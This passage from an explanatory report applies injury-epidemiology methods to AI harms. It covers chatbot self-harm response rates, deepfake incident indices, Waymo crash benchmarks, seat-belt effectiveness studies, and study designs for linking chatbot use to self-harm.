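| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Receding: continue as before |

If either trend is too uncertain, the question is "unclassifiable". The labels describe trends, not the amount of harm, so a "mitigating" problem can still hurt more people every year.

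### Chatbots and self-harm

Nobody publishes the number of conversations that fit the self-harm question, so Mengesha and colleagues combined partial sources. They estimated that chatbots had 34 million weekly users in the United States in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025, based on ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the proportion of its users who are American. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers applied that percentage to every chatbot in both years.

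The harm estimate uses OpenAI's tests of how its models respond to difficult conversations about self-harm. It takes the share of undesired responses to be about 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October, and multiplies the number of conversations each month by that month's share.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
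| Harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful responses per 100 conversations | 60 | 33 | × 0.56 |

Harm per conversation fell by nearly half while total harm grew by two-thirds, which puts the problem in the "mitigating" class.

To allow for error, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm figure could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5. A program drew many random sets of values from these ranges and classified each set. It then moved some weight to "unclassifiable" because the direction of the trends differed between sets. The final weights were 58.6 per cent for mitigating, 31.6 per cent for unclassifiable and 9.8 per cent for escalating. Without that adjustment, the same inputs give roughly 82 per cent for mitigating and 14 per cent for escalating. The error ranges were rough judgements, so the decimal places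 mean little.

The bigger problem is that the harm figure is the number of conversations multiplied by a test result, so dividing it by conversations mostly gives back the test result. The 60 per cent for 2024 is OpenAI's test figure. OpenAI chose "challenging" conversations for these tests, so its models probably did better in ordinary ones, and the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably too high. The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as unrelated, although the harm estimate is calculated from the exposure estimate.

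The test results are uncertain. The shares that Mengesha and colleagues used imply that undesired responses fell by 87 per cent between GPT-4o, the older model behind ChatGPT, and the version of October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claims reductions of 65 to 80 per cent across mental health conversations. According to KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm*, clinicians who reviewed difficult cases found a drop of only 52 per cent from GPT-4o. If that smaller drop is right and happened as early as August 2025, there would have been about 5 million undesired responses that year, and the rate would have fallen by about 30 per cent instead of 44.

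The estimate depends almost entirely on OpenAI's figures, which the company itself calls rough, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80 to around 60 per cent over the two years, so a growing part of the estimate covers products that OpenAI did not test. These include chatbots that play a character or companion, which are popular with teenagers. Most of the well-known suicide cases involve teenagers, and an average over all users could hide a rising rate among teenagers.

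Yearly totals also don't show changes within 2025. On the same assumptions, monthly harmful responses rose from about 130,000 in January 2024 to around 600,000 in July 2025, then fell back to about 130,000 by December 2025. The yearly total was still higher in 2025 than in 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

Finally, these figures count hazards, not injuries. Injuries would rise and fall with bad responses only if the same share of bad responses led to injury each year, and nobody has measured that share. News databases cannot supply the missing injury counts. After removing duplicates and general articles from the OECD's monitor, Mengesha and colleagues found one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025. A program that read the AI Incident Database put the 2025 figure between 10,014 and 110,025, mainly because two entries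 described whole groups of users or chatbots.

ChatGPT's default model probably became less likely to respond badly in these conversations. The estimate gives little reason to believe that other chatbots did too, or that fewer people were hurt per conversation.

### Software popularity as a stand-in for exposure

Mengesha and colleagues had less success with harms that people cause on purpose, such as investment scams that use deepfakes (fake but realistic images, video or audio). Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but nobody knows how many people the scammers approached, because criminals do not report their failed attempts. The researchers therefore labelled the deepfake scams "unclassifiable", as they did AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms.

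Abraham and colleagues tried to get round this by measuring how available deepfake software is. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake projects on GitHub, a code-sharing website where users star projects to bookmark them or show approval. Each star lost half its weight every 24 months, because old tools fall out of use. They compared this index with 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database from March 2017 to September 2025.

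Their statistical model predicted each month's incidents from the star index, worldwide Google searches for "deepfake" and a smooth trend over time. They then looked for lasting shifts in the difference between actual and predicted incidents (actual minus predicted). Recorded incidents surged in 2023, but this difference shifted upwards in March 2022 and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months. The result held when they changed the half-life to 6 or 12 months. Incidents tended to rise with searches, but the link was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.121).

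GitHub stars are a poor measure of exposure because someone who makes a thousand videos with a project adds no more to the count than someone who stars it and never runs it. The index also leaves out commercial apps and voice-cloning services, which may account for much of the fraud. Stars depend on publicity too, so a famous deepfake could raise both the incident count and the exposure estimate.

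The scale of the index is also a problem. A denominator has to keep the true proportions, but Abraham and colleagues rescaled the index to run from 10 to 100, which makes exposure appear to grow tenfold between its lowest and highest months regardless of the actual change in stars. Recorded incidents rose 66-fold, from about 0.2 a month before mid-2020 to 13.2 a month in 2025. The incident rate therefore rose more than sixfold if exposure grew tenfold, but fell by a third if exposure grew a hundredfold.

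The smooth trend makes the result even harder to interpret. The researchers fitted it to the same incidents, so a positive gap means there were more incidents than the fitted curve predicts, which is different from more harm per use. In one version of the analysis, risk had returned to near its historical average by 2025, when recorded incidents were at their highest. Abraham and colleagues say it is an open question whether the risk really fell or the star index just grew faster than the incidents.

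The study is reasonable evidence that deepfake incidents rose and stayed higher, but it cannot show whether deepfake tools became more or less harmful per use. To find that out, researchers would do better to survey a random sample of people every year and ask whether they had received a deepfake scam and whether they had lost money to one. This would measure exposure and harm in the same people without relying on the press or the scammers for data.

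### Driverless cars and the human benchmark

Driverless cars have the best denominator of any AI system because they record every mile they drive. Up to June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo publishes crash rates as the number of vehicles involved in crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
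|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The results have been stable as the service has grown. An earlier Waymo update, covering about 170 million miles, reported differences of 92, 82 and 83 per cent for the same three outcomes.

The human benchmark is harder to calculate than the Waymo figures. Waymo starts with police records and mileage estimates for ordinary passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Location matters because human drivers are in 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in the Phoenix benchmark and 6.71 in the San Francisco benchmark. If the benchmark were a national average, a company could look safer by operating on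 quiet streets.

The rates being compared must also use the same unit, either crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that crashes once in 100 miles has the same record as each of them, but it would look twice as dangerous if an analyst compared it with the rate of one crash in 200 miles. Nationally, the human rate is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

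There are several reasons to question the comparison.

Robotaxi companies must report minor collisions that human drivers often don't report. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported to police, and raises the human benchmark to compensate. Without this correction, the injury benchmark would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would be 74 per cent instead of 82. The correction is a national estimate and may be wrong for particular cities. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on those outcomes.

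The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study in which, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so newer equipment explains little of the gap. A benchmark for sober drivers is much harder to calculate because nobody has a good local estimate of how far they travel. All drivers are the right comparison for a regulator who wants to know the effect of replacing today's traffic, but not for one who wants to know whether the software drives as well as a careful person.

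**Empty cars.** A robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger is empty, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved cars with no passengers. Among crashes above a set level of severity, someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless ones and 66 per cent of the human ones. The driverless figure rose to 44 per cent when Jang counted only cars with passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. Having fewer people in cars does mean fewer injuries, but a passenger deciding whether to get in needs the rate for occupied cars.

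**Rare outcomes.** About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If driverless cars were just as deadly, they would still have about a 5 per cent chance of covering 250 million miles without a death. A company would therefore need to drive roughly that far without a death to show that its cars were less deadly than average, or nearly 400 million miles with one death.

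An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, supports the overall result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how IIHS researchers read the reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.3 per million. Collision Repair Mag reports that human drivers had 900,509 in 222 billion miles, or 4.1 per million. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. Its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

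The result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report. They counted 22 per cent of all companies' crashes as reportable. When Jang applied a similar test with a language model, about 27 per cent were reportable or possibly reportable. If Waymo's 64 crashes rose in the same proportion, its advantage over human drivers would shrink from 68 to about 61 per cent. The comparison also varies widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin figure is almost meaningless because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, and an average human driver would have had about two crashes in that distance.

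Mengesha and colleagues calculated that driverless cars from all companies had 9.4 reported crashes per million miles in 2024 and about 5.5 in 2025, and they gave "mitigating" a weight of 91 per cent. But NHTSA narrowed its reporting rules during 2025. The narrower rules would explain the whole drop if they removed about 42 per cent of the reports that would otherwise have been filed that year. Nobody has worked out how many they did remove, so the 91 per cent weight is too high.

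### Estimating exposure from the crashes themselves

Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers cannot calculate crash rates for its competitors. They can sometimes use a method called induced exposure, which uses the number of crashes of one kind to estimate how much a group of cars drives.

When nobody knows how far two groups of cars drove, the number of times each group was hit from behind can serve as a rough measure of how much it drove. This assumes that a car's chance of being hit from behind depends mainly on how much it is on the road. Researchers used this method to study automatic emergency braking, which should stop a car from hitting others but should not affect whether others hit it.

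| | Cars with automatic braking | Cars without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hit another car from behind | 50 | 200 |
| Were hit from behind | 100 | 200 |
| Ratio | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The cars with automatic braking were hit half as many times as the cars without it, which suggests that they drove half as far. Over that distance they would be expected to hit 100 cars, but they hit 50, so the system seems to have halved the risk of hitting another car.

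Jang applied this to driverless cars. Among human drivers the ratio is 1, since every ordinary rear-end crash has one car in front and one behind. For driverless cars it was 0.121 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), meaning they rear-ended another car about once for every eight times another car rear-ended them. Excluding Waymo, the ratio was 0.143, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.45, so we can still learn little from this method about the companies that keep their mileage secret.

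The method works only if driverless cars get hit from behind as often per mile as other cars. If they braked so abruptly that others hit them twice as often, their ratio would halve even though their own driving hadn't improved. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for this reason in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. Automatic braking affects one kind of crash, but a driverless system controls the whole car and could change how often every kind happens. The objection is sound, although they all work for Waymo, the one company whose mileage makes the method unnecessary.

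According to the abstract of the insurers' study, *Rise of the machines*, Waymo's cars hit others from behind 91 per cent less often per mile than human drivers do, and others hit them from behind 40 per cent less often. The assumption is therefore wrong for Waymo, and the error makes its cars look worse than they are. Induced exposure would put their relative risk of hitting another car from behind at 0.09/0.60, or 0.15, when the true figure is 0.09. That estimate is two-thirds too high but still leads to the right conclusion. If the real difference were smaller, an error of that size could reverse the result.

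The choice of crash data also matters. When Jang had a language model read the companies' written accounts, it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded point of contact showed the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. The model tended to adopt the companies' framing, so Jang used the contact data for the main estimate.

### The usage data companies would have to release

NHTSA's order makes companies report crashes but not miles driven. The AI incident laws in California, New York and the EU similarly require reports of incidents but not of how much people use the systems. Scanlon and colleagues want driverless car companies to publish their mileage in enough detail for researchers to match it with local human driving. For other AI systems, the equivalent data on use might look like this.

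| System | Exposure to report | Useful breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Miles driven without a human driver | Area, road type, time of day, passengers on board |
| Chatbots | Conversations, including those on sensitive topics | Month, country, age group, model version |
| Agents | Tasks and hours of operation | Tools, internet access, degree of supervision |
| Medical AI | Decisions in which a clinician saw a recommendation | Hospital, purpose, patient group |
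| Hiring software | Applicants it ranked or rejected | Type of job, race, gender |

Breakdowns by group are as important as totals. Santoro notes that nearly all of the largest American companies use software to track job applicants, but that nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences. Even with that number, a low overall rate of wrongful rejection could hide a high rate in one group.

Companies would also need a common definition of each unit. A chatbot company that counted every automated test message as a conversation could cut its published rate of harm without making anyone safer.

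Privacy is a serious objection to releasing raw data. A detailed record of a robotaxi's movements could show where a passenger lives or which clinic they visited. Waymo instead publishes the total miles driven in each small area of a city, which is enough to adjust the human benchmark. Chatbot companies could likewise publish monthly totals and leave out any group so small that its members might be identifiable. But to count conversations about suicide, a company has to scan private conversations. OpenAI already does this, so publishing its totals would add little risk. A smaller company that doesn't would have to start, and a regulator might do better to ask it for a small random sample.

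The commercial objection to disclosing usage figures is that competitors could learn how fast a product is growing and which markets it depends on. This objection is weaker when companies already announce their total users, as OpenAI did when ChatGPT had roughly 800 million a week. An agency could also collect the figures in confidence and publish only rates. If it published incident counts as well, it would have to round or delay the figures, because anyone could otherwise work out the usage. For example, 40 incidents at a rate of 2 per million conversations means 20 million conversations. The public can follow one company's trend using only an index of its usage, with the first year set at 100, but needs the actual numbers to compare companies.

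Companies may also fear unfair comparisons. A chatbot that many people turn to in a crisis could be linked to more harm per conversation than one that people use to write code, even if it responds better. Using a separate denominator for each kind of conversation would remove much of this unfairness.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the organisation with the best exposure data often has an interest in the result. They do not think this invalidates its analysis, but they want it to disclose its definitions and methods, and others to repeat the work where possible. Researchers can already check Waymo's crash counts against NHTSA's public files, but the mileage figures come only from Waymo. An agency with access to a company's logs could recount the miles or conversations for a few randomly chosen days and compare the results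 with the published totals.

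## Finding out what caused the harm and what prevents it

An accurate rate shows whether harm is becoming more or less common, but not why. If self-harm per million chatbot conversations falls in the month a company adds a safeguard, the safeguard may have worked, or the company may have gained many new users who only want help with homework. To tell which, researchers would need to know what would have happened to the same users without the safeguard. They can't observe that, so they look for a comparison group that is as similar as possible except for the safeguard.

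Injury researchers had the same problem with seat belts. Cornell's early data suggested that belts prevented about a third of major and fatal injuries, but only a small minority of people wore belts in the 1960s, and they had chosen to.

### Bohlin's 28,000 Volvo crashes

In 1959 Volvo made the three-point belt, which restrains both the hips and the chest, standard in the front seats of its cars in Sweden. *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases* (Bohlin, 1967) compared front-seat occupants who were wearing this belt when they crashed with those who were not. Most of the 37,511 occupants were in one of two car models, so differences between vehicles could explain little of the result.

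Volvo insured every car it sold in Sweden against crash damage for five years. According to *A Statistical Traffic Accident Analysis* (Asberg, 1973), the company collected its data when owners brought damaged cars to a dealer for repair. The study therefore included crashes in which nobody was hurt, which the Cornell project had missed.

On average, 26 per cent of the belts were in use. The injury counts below come from a 1968 newspaper report, *Value of Belts*, in The Press, and the numbers of occupants are estimated from that 26 per cent.

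| | Belted | Unbelted |
|---|---|---|
| Front-seat occupants | about 9,750 | about 27,760 |
| Deaths | 3 | 48 |
| Serious injuries | 73 | 423 |

If belts had made no difference, about 17 of the belted people would have died. Three did, a reduction of about 82 per cent. The newspaper's counts may include some people in back seats, but *Lap Belts and Three-Point Belts* (1975), from the Dutch road safety research institute SWOV, gives nearly the same result from Bohlin's data, with reductions of 83 per cent for drivers and 80 per cent for passengers. By the same method, belts reduced serious injuries by about half. But three deaths is so few that, allowing for chance in that number alone, the true reduction in deaths could be anywhere from just under 50 to about 96 per cent.

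The Volvo study became famous for finding that no belted person died in a crash below 60 miles per hour, while unbelted people died at speeds as low as 12. SWOV warned against reading too much into this. A heavy truck that hits the side of a car can kill a belted person at low speed, and it was probably luck that the Volvo sample contained no such crash.

A bigger problem, as in other field studies of belts, is that careful drivers may have been more likely both to wear belts and to have milder crashes. Bohlin compared people in crashes at similar speeds, which removes some of this bias. Age probably biased the results in the opposite direction, because older people wore belts more often and are more likely to die in a similar crash. Evans (2001), in *Age and Fatality Risk from Similar Severity Impacts*, estimated that a man's risk of dying from the same impact rises by about 2.5 per cent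 a year after the age of 20, so that at 70 it is 3.5 times as high as at 20. Bohlin's figures don't show which bias was larger. He also had an interest in the result, because he worked for the company that made the belts.

Later Volvo studies found smaller reductions in injuries overall. Asberg found that 17.4 per cent of belted drivers were hurt, compared with 25.5 per cent of unbelted ones, a reduction of 32 per cent. Asberg's sample contained more severe crashes, and investigators recorded every bruise, whereas owners in the 1967 study had probably not mentioned slight injuries. *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt* (Bohlin, 1977) reports that in about 5,000 crashes from 1974 to 1976, belts reduced all injuries by 24 per cent and serious ones by 68 per cent. A claim that a safeguard is "68 per cent effective" therefore means little unless it specifies which harm the safeguard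 reduces.

Bohlin believed that the 1967 results were decisive in the debates over whether the United States should keep its new shoulder belt requirement, due to take effect in January 1968, and whether Australia should make people wear belts. If he was right, the American rule came before the best evidence for it, and that evidence then helped keep the rule in place.

### Using the other person in the car as the control

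By the 1980s FARS, the national census of fatal crashes, recorded far more deaths than Volvo's files, but it left out crashes that everyone survived. Evans (1986), in *The Effectiveness of Safety Belts in Preventing Fatalities*, addressed this with a method called double-pair comparison. It looks at cars carrying two people, at least one of whom died, and uses what happened to one of them as a measure of how dangerous the crash was.

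In this invented example, none of the front passengers wore a belt.

| | Drivers killed | Passengers killed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with a belted driver | 60 | 100 | 0.6 |
| Cars with an unbelted driver | 480 | 400 | 1.2 |

The second row shows that unbelted drivers die 1.2 times as often as the passengers beside them, so the driver's seat must be more dangerous in these cars. Belts reduced this ratio to 0.6 (first row), halving the driver's risk. The first row alone might suggest a reduction of only 40 per cent, because it doesn't account for the extra danger of the driver's seat.

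Suppose an unbelted driver's risk is *k* times the passenger's, and a belt multiplies the driver's risk by *r*. The ratio of driver deaths to passenger deaths is then *kr* in the first row and *k* in the second, and dividing the first by the second leaves *r*. If belted drivers have fewer or milder crashes, fewer drivers and fewer passengers die, and the ratio stays the same. The method also doesn't need data on cars in which both people survived, because they add no deaths to either column.

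The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- The driver's belt does not change the passenger's risk. This would fail if unbelted drivers were often thrown against their passengers.
- Apart from the belt, the driver's risk relative to the passenger's is the same in both rows. If belted drivers had more crashes in which something hit the driver's side, *k* would differ between the rows. It would also differ if they travelled with older passengers, so Evans matched passengers by age in the later study.
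- The records show correctly who wore a belt.
- Wearing a belt does not change how people drive. The method measures survival in a crash and cannot detect extra crashes.

Evans's 46 estimates, made with different kinds of companion, averaged 41 per cent, with a standard error of 4. Kahane (2000), in *Fatality Reduction by Safety Belts for Front-Seat Occupants*, applied the method to 30,665 cars from 1977 to 1985 and found that belts reduced fatalities by 50 per cent for drivers and 41 per cent for front passengers. The estimate for drivers was almost the same whether the passengers wore belts (50.1 per cent) or not (50.3 per cent), which gives some support to the first two assumptions.

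In 1976 NHTSA estimated, mostly from simple comparisons of belted and unbelted people, that belts prevented 60 per cent of deaths. By 1984 it had lowered this to 45 per cent, after its analysts adjusted for crash severity and looked at 11 countries and Canadian provinces where belt laws had raised use. The falls in deaths there implied an average effect of 47 per cent.

The third assumption failed soon afterwards. New York's belt law took effect in December 1984, and 21 states had belt laws by August 1986. People who survived a crash now had a reason to tell the police that they had been wearing a belt, while officers could often see whether the dead had worn one. In Kahane's example, 20 of 100 unbelted people in crashes die, compared with 11 of 100 belted people, so belts reduce the risk of death by 45 per cent. If 15 of the unbelted survivors say they wore belts, the apparent death rates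 become 20 in 85 for unbelted people and 11 in 115 for belted people, and the apparent reduction is 59 per cent. Estimates from real data rose in the same way, to 55 per cent for 1982 to 1987.

NHTSA kept its figure of 45 per cent and began to scale down the newer results. It chose the correction to match the older estimates, so the corrected results cannot independently confirm those estimates. Kahane therefore also checked belt use among the dead against roadside surveys, and a later NHTSA analysis again found that crash records overstate belt use.

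AI reporting laws could create the same bias. If a law penalised companies for letting agents work unsupervised, companies might record some unsupervised tasks as supervised when nothing went wrong. Investigators would look more closely at the tasks that caused harm and record them correctly. Supervision would then appear to prevent more harm than it does.

### Can crash data show causes at all?

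The economists Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that most of this research is fundamentally flawed. In their view, studies of crashes cannot show how a safety measure affects deaths, because they leave out all the trips on which nobody crashed. Crash data can at best show how a seat belt affects the risk of dying in a crash, but not whether belted people take more risks and crash more often, as Peltzman's theory predicts.

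Maheshri and Winston prefer studies that compare death rates in whole states as belt laws took effect at different times. These studies count all deaths, including those caused by changes in driving. They estimate that deaths fell by around 10 per cent, compared with 40 to 60 per cent in laboratory and crash studies. Maheshri and Winston attribute the gap to bias in the crash studies.

Bias is probably not the whole explanation, because the two kinds of study estimate different quantities, as Maheshri and Winston acknowledge. Suppose a law raises belt use from 40 to 60 per cent, and belts reduce each wearer's risk of death by 45 per cent. Even if nobody drove differently, deaths would fall by only 11 per cent, from 82 to 73 per cent of what they would be if nobody wore a belt. Maheshri and Winston also describe Evans's sample as consisting only of pairs in which one person wore a belt and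 the other did not. Such pairs made up 4 per cent of the cars in Kahane's data, although each comparison needs some of them.

Swedish figures from Bohlin's 1977 paper give the critics better support. Sweden made front-seat belts compulsory in January 1975. In Volvo's crash records, belt use rose from about 50 to over 90 per cent, and the share of drivers with serious or fatal injuries fell from 2.34 to 1.29 per cent. But nationwide, about 640 car occupants a year died in the five years before the law, 620 in 1975 and an estimated 670 in 1976. If belt use rose as much nationwide as it did among Volvo owners, belts that prevent 45 per cent of deaths should have reduced the total by about 23 per cent. Bohlin suggested that Sweden had less to gain because belt use was already high and the death rate low. More traffic or riskier driving could also explain the result, but crash records alone would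 not have shown whether either had occurred.

The two kinds of study inform different decisions. A driver deciding whether to fasten a belt can rely on the crash studies, while a legislator needs to know what happens to deaths after a law passes. Similarly, a company can test whether a safeguard improves a chatbot's replies to suicidal users, but that does not measure whether fewer people harm themselves. Some users might stop confiding in the chatbot or switch to one without the safeguard.

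### Treating AI as an exposure

Researchers have only begun to plan studies of this kind for AI. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework borrowed from air pollution research, which distinguishes between the pollution in a city's air and the amount each resident breathes in. The paper defines personal exposure as deliberate use of AI, such as asking a chatbot for health advice. Ambient exposure comes from AI that affects people whether or not they use it, such as software that sorts patients in an emergency department or chooses what appears in a news feed.

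People who never use a chatbot may still be exposed to AI, so a study that only compared AI users with non-users could miss much of AI's effect. AI can also have different roles in the chain of causes, and an analyst has to decide which one applies.

| Role of AI | Meaning | Example from Parikh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The possible cause under study | A teenager's daily use of a companion chatbot affects depression |
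| Confounder | Something that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome | Algorithms that choose content distort a study of social media and depression |
| Mediator | A step between a cause and its effect | Income affects access to good AI tools, which affects health decisions |
| Effect modifier | Something that makes another effect stronger or weaker | Good AI advice reduces the harm from a doctor's inexperience |

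Researchers should adjust for confounders, but adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect they want to measure. Parikh and colleagues say that direct evidence for the last two roles is still scarce.

They also want researchers to measure more than whether somebody uses AI. For individuals, they list access, which tools a person uses, how much and for what purpose, and how dependent the person becomes. For institutions, they list regulation, the platform's rules and safety filters, and properties of the model, such as its training data and how often it changes. A survey that measured only hours of use would not distinguish a teenager who spends an hour a day practising French with a chatbot from one who spends an hour a night using it for comfort.

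What people use AI for also varies between groups. Parikh and colleagues analyse a survey of 1,163 American adults, 57 per cent of whom used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Thirty per cent of Black adults used AI for health, compared with 16 per cent of white adults and 9 per cent of Hispanic adults, though the samples for each group were small.

AI is in some ways harder to study than pollution. A chatbot adapts to each user, so two people using the same product have different exposures, and the company may replace the model during a study. One person's use can also change what an algorithm shows to that person's friends, so people in the unexposed group may be partly exposed.

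### Why distressed people may use chatbots more

Suppose a survey finds that teenagers who use chatbots heavily are more likely to harm themselves. The chatbots may be causing harm, but distressed teenagers may also turn to chatbots for support. In the invented population below, chatbots have no effect on self-harm. One teenager in ten is distressed. Half of the distressed teenagers use chatbots heavily, compared with a tenth of the others. In a year, 20 per cent of distressed teenagers and 1 per cent of the others harm themselves, regardless of how much they use chatbots.

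| | Heavy users | Self-harm | Other teenagers | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 500 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Not distressed | 900 | 9 | 8,100 | 81 |
| Total | 1,400 | 109 (7.8%) | 8,600 | 181 (2.1%) |

Heavy chatbot users harm themselves 3.7 times as often as other teenagers, although chatbots have no effect on self-harm. If chatbots prevented a quarter of the self-harm among heavy users, those users would still have 2.8 times the risk of other teenagers.

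In this example, comparing distressed teenagers only with each other solves the problem. In real life, distress changes from week to week, and earlier chatbot use may have contributed to it. If so, distress is both a confounder and a mediator, and simply adjusting for it will give the wrong answer. Statisticians have methods for exposures that change over time, but these methods require repeated measurements of both distress and chatbot use.

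### Four ways to study chatbots and self-harm

| Design | What researchers compare | Main weakness here |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort | Later harm among people who use chatbots more and less | Distressed people may choose to use chatbots more |
| Case-control | Past chatbot use of people who harmed themselves and similar people who did not | Patients and families may remember use differently after a crisis |
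| Self-controlled | Periods of heavy and light use in the same person's life | A bad week can lead to both chatbot use and self-harm |
| Staggered release | Groups that receive a change at different times | The effect may be too diluted to see |

Parikh and colleagues outline a cohort study of depression. It would enrol 13- to 17-year-olds who had never been diagnosed with depression and follow their chatbot use for 12 months through questionnaires and app logs. Researchers would count participants as depressed if they received a diagnosis or scored at least 11 on a standard questionnaire. They would adjust for earlier mental health, family income and education, social media use and friendships. This is a sensible design for depression, which is fairly common, but a cohort would have to be enormous to include enough suicides to study.

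A case-control study needs far fewer people because it starts with those who have been harmed. Suppose 60 of 200 teenagers treated for self-harm had used a companion chatbot in the previous month, compared with 60 of 400 similar teenagers who had not self-harmed. The odds of use are 60 to 140 in the first group and 60 to 340 in the second, so the odds ratio is about 2.4. Chat logs would be a more reliable record of use than memory, but they would not rule out that teenagers who were already distressed may have sought out the chatbot.

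A self-controlled study compares each person with themselves at different times, so things that stay the same, such as family history or temperament, cannot explain the result. Suppose that 100 teenagers each harmed themselves once in a year, and each used a chatbot heavily in 13 of the 52 weeks. If heavy use and self-harm were unrelated, about 25 of the episodes would fall in the heavy weeks. If 40 did, the rate in those weeks would be twice as high as in the others. But the design cannot rule out that a breakup or bullying caused both the heavy use and the self-harm in the same week.

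Staggered release deals with this problem best, because the company, rather than users' own distress, determines when people receive a change. Suppose a company introduces a new safeguard in half of a country's regions in March and in the rest in September. By August, emergency visits for self-harm have fallen from 50 to 44 per 100,000 teenagers in the first group, and from 50 to 48 in the regions still waiting. The estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, a reduction of 4 visits per 100,000. Choosing the first regions at random would make the comparison stronger. Maheshri and Winston describe a similar opportunity in cars, where driver-assistance features reached different versions of the same model at different times.

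Dilution could still hide a real effect. If chatbots contributed to 2 per cent of emergency visits and the safeguard prevented half of those, total visits would fall by only 1 per cent. With *n* visits in each group, the standard error of the relative difference is about the square root of 2/*n*. For a 1 per cent fall to be twice its standard error, each group would need about 80,000 visits. Linking hospital records to chatbot use, with patients' consent, would greatly reduce that number. It would also be unethical for a company to delay a safeguard for a study when it already has good evidence that the safeguard saves lives.

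These designs are still mostly plans. Parikh and colleagues report that, as of 2026, no nationally representative survey linked AI use to health outcomes, and nobody had set up long-term cohorts to do so. They report that companion chatbots foster emotional dependency in adolescents, but one of their two sources is a lawsuit, settled in January 2026, containing one family's allegations. They also cite a randomised trial by Fang and colleagues (2025) that followed chatbot users over time. A trial can show which type of chatbot is safer if researchers assign the types at random. But if participants choose how much to use the chatbot, a difference between heavy and light users could arise because distressed people choose to use it more.

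Existing research cannot establish how much self-harm chatbots cause or prevent. Company logs alone will not show this either, because they have no data on people who don't use the chatbots. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on these logs to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

### Which AI harms allow these studies

Companies and regulators can already use the reasoning behind the double-pair comparison. They need a second kind of harm that the safeguard should not affect, but for which complaints rise with use and reporting in the same way. Suppose a chatbot company receives 100 complaints about replies on self-harm and 200 about wrong drug doses. It adds a safeguard for self-harm only, and a year later it receives 90 and 360. Self-harm complaints have barely fallen, but their ratio to dose complaints has dropped from 0.5 to 0.25. This suggests that the safeguard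 halved the number of self-harm complaints that would otherwise have been expected as use and reporting grew. The comparison would fail if news coverage made people report bad replies about self-harm but not about doses.

Driverless cars and medical AI are the most promising subjects for stronger study designs. Driverless cars record their mileage and receive software updates, which a company could send to some cars before others. Hospitals adopt AI tools at different times and already record what happens to their patients, including those who never know that AI was involved.

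Researchers cannot reliably follow people who have and have not been exposed to deepfake fraud, because many victims do not know they have seen a deepfake. But banks could test a remedy, such as a delay on unusual transfers, by introducing it in randomly chosen branches first and comparing customers' losses there with losses at other branches. As in Haddon's example of pasteurised milk, they could learn whether the measure works without knowing how each fraud began.

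A change that reaches everyone at once, such as a new algorithm for ranking a worldwide news feed, is much harder to study. Comparing countries with different laws, as Parikh and colleagues suggest, may sometimes help. China, for example, requires companies to let people opt out of recommendation algorithms. But such countries also differ in many other ways, so this evidence would be weaker than evidence from a staggered release within one country.

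## Crash tests and AI evaluations

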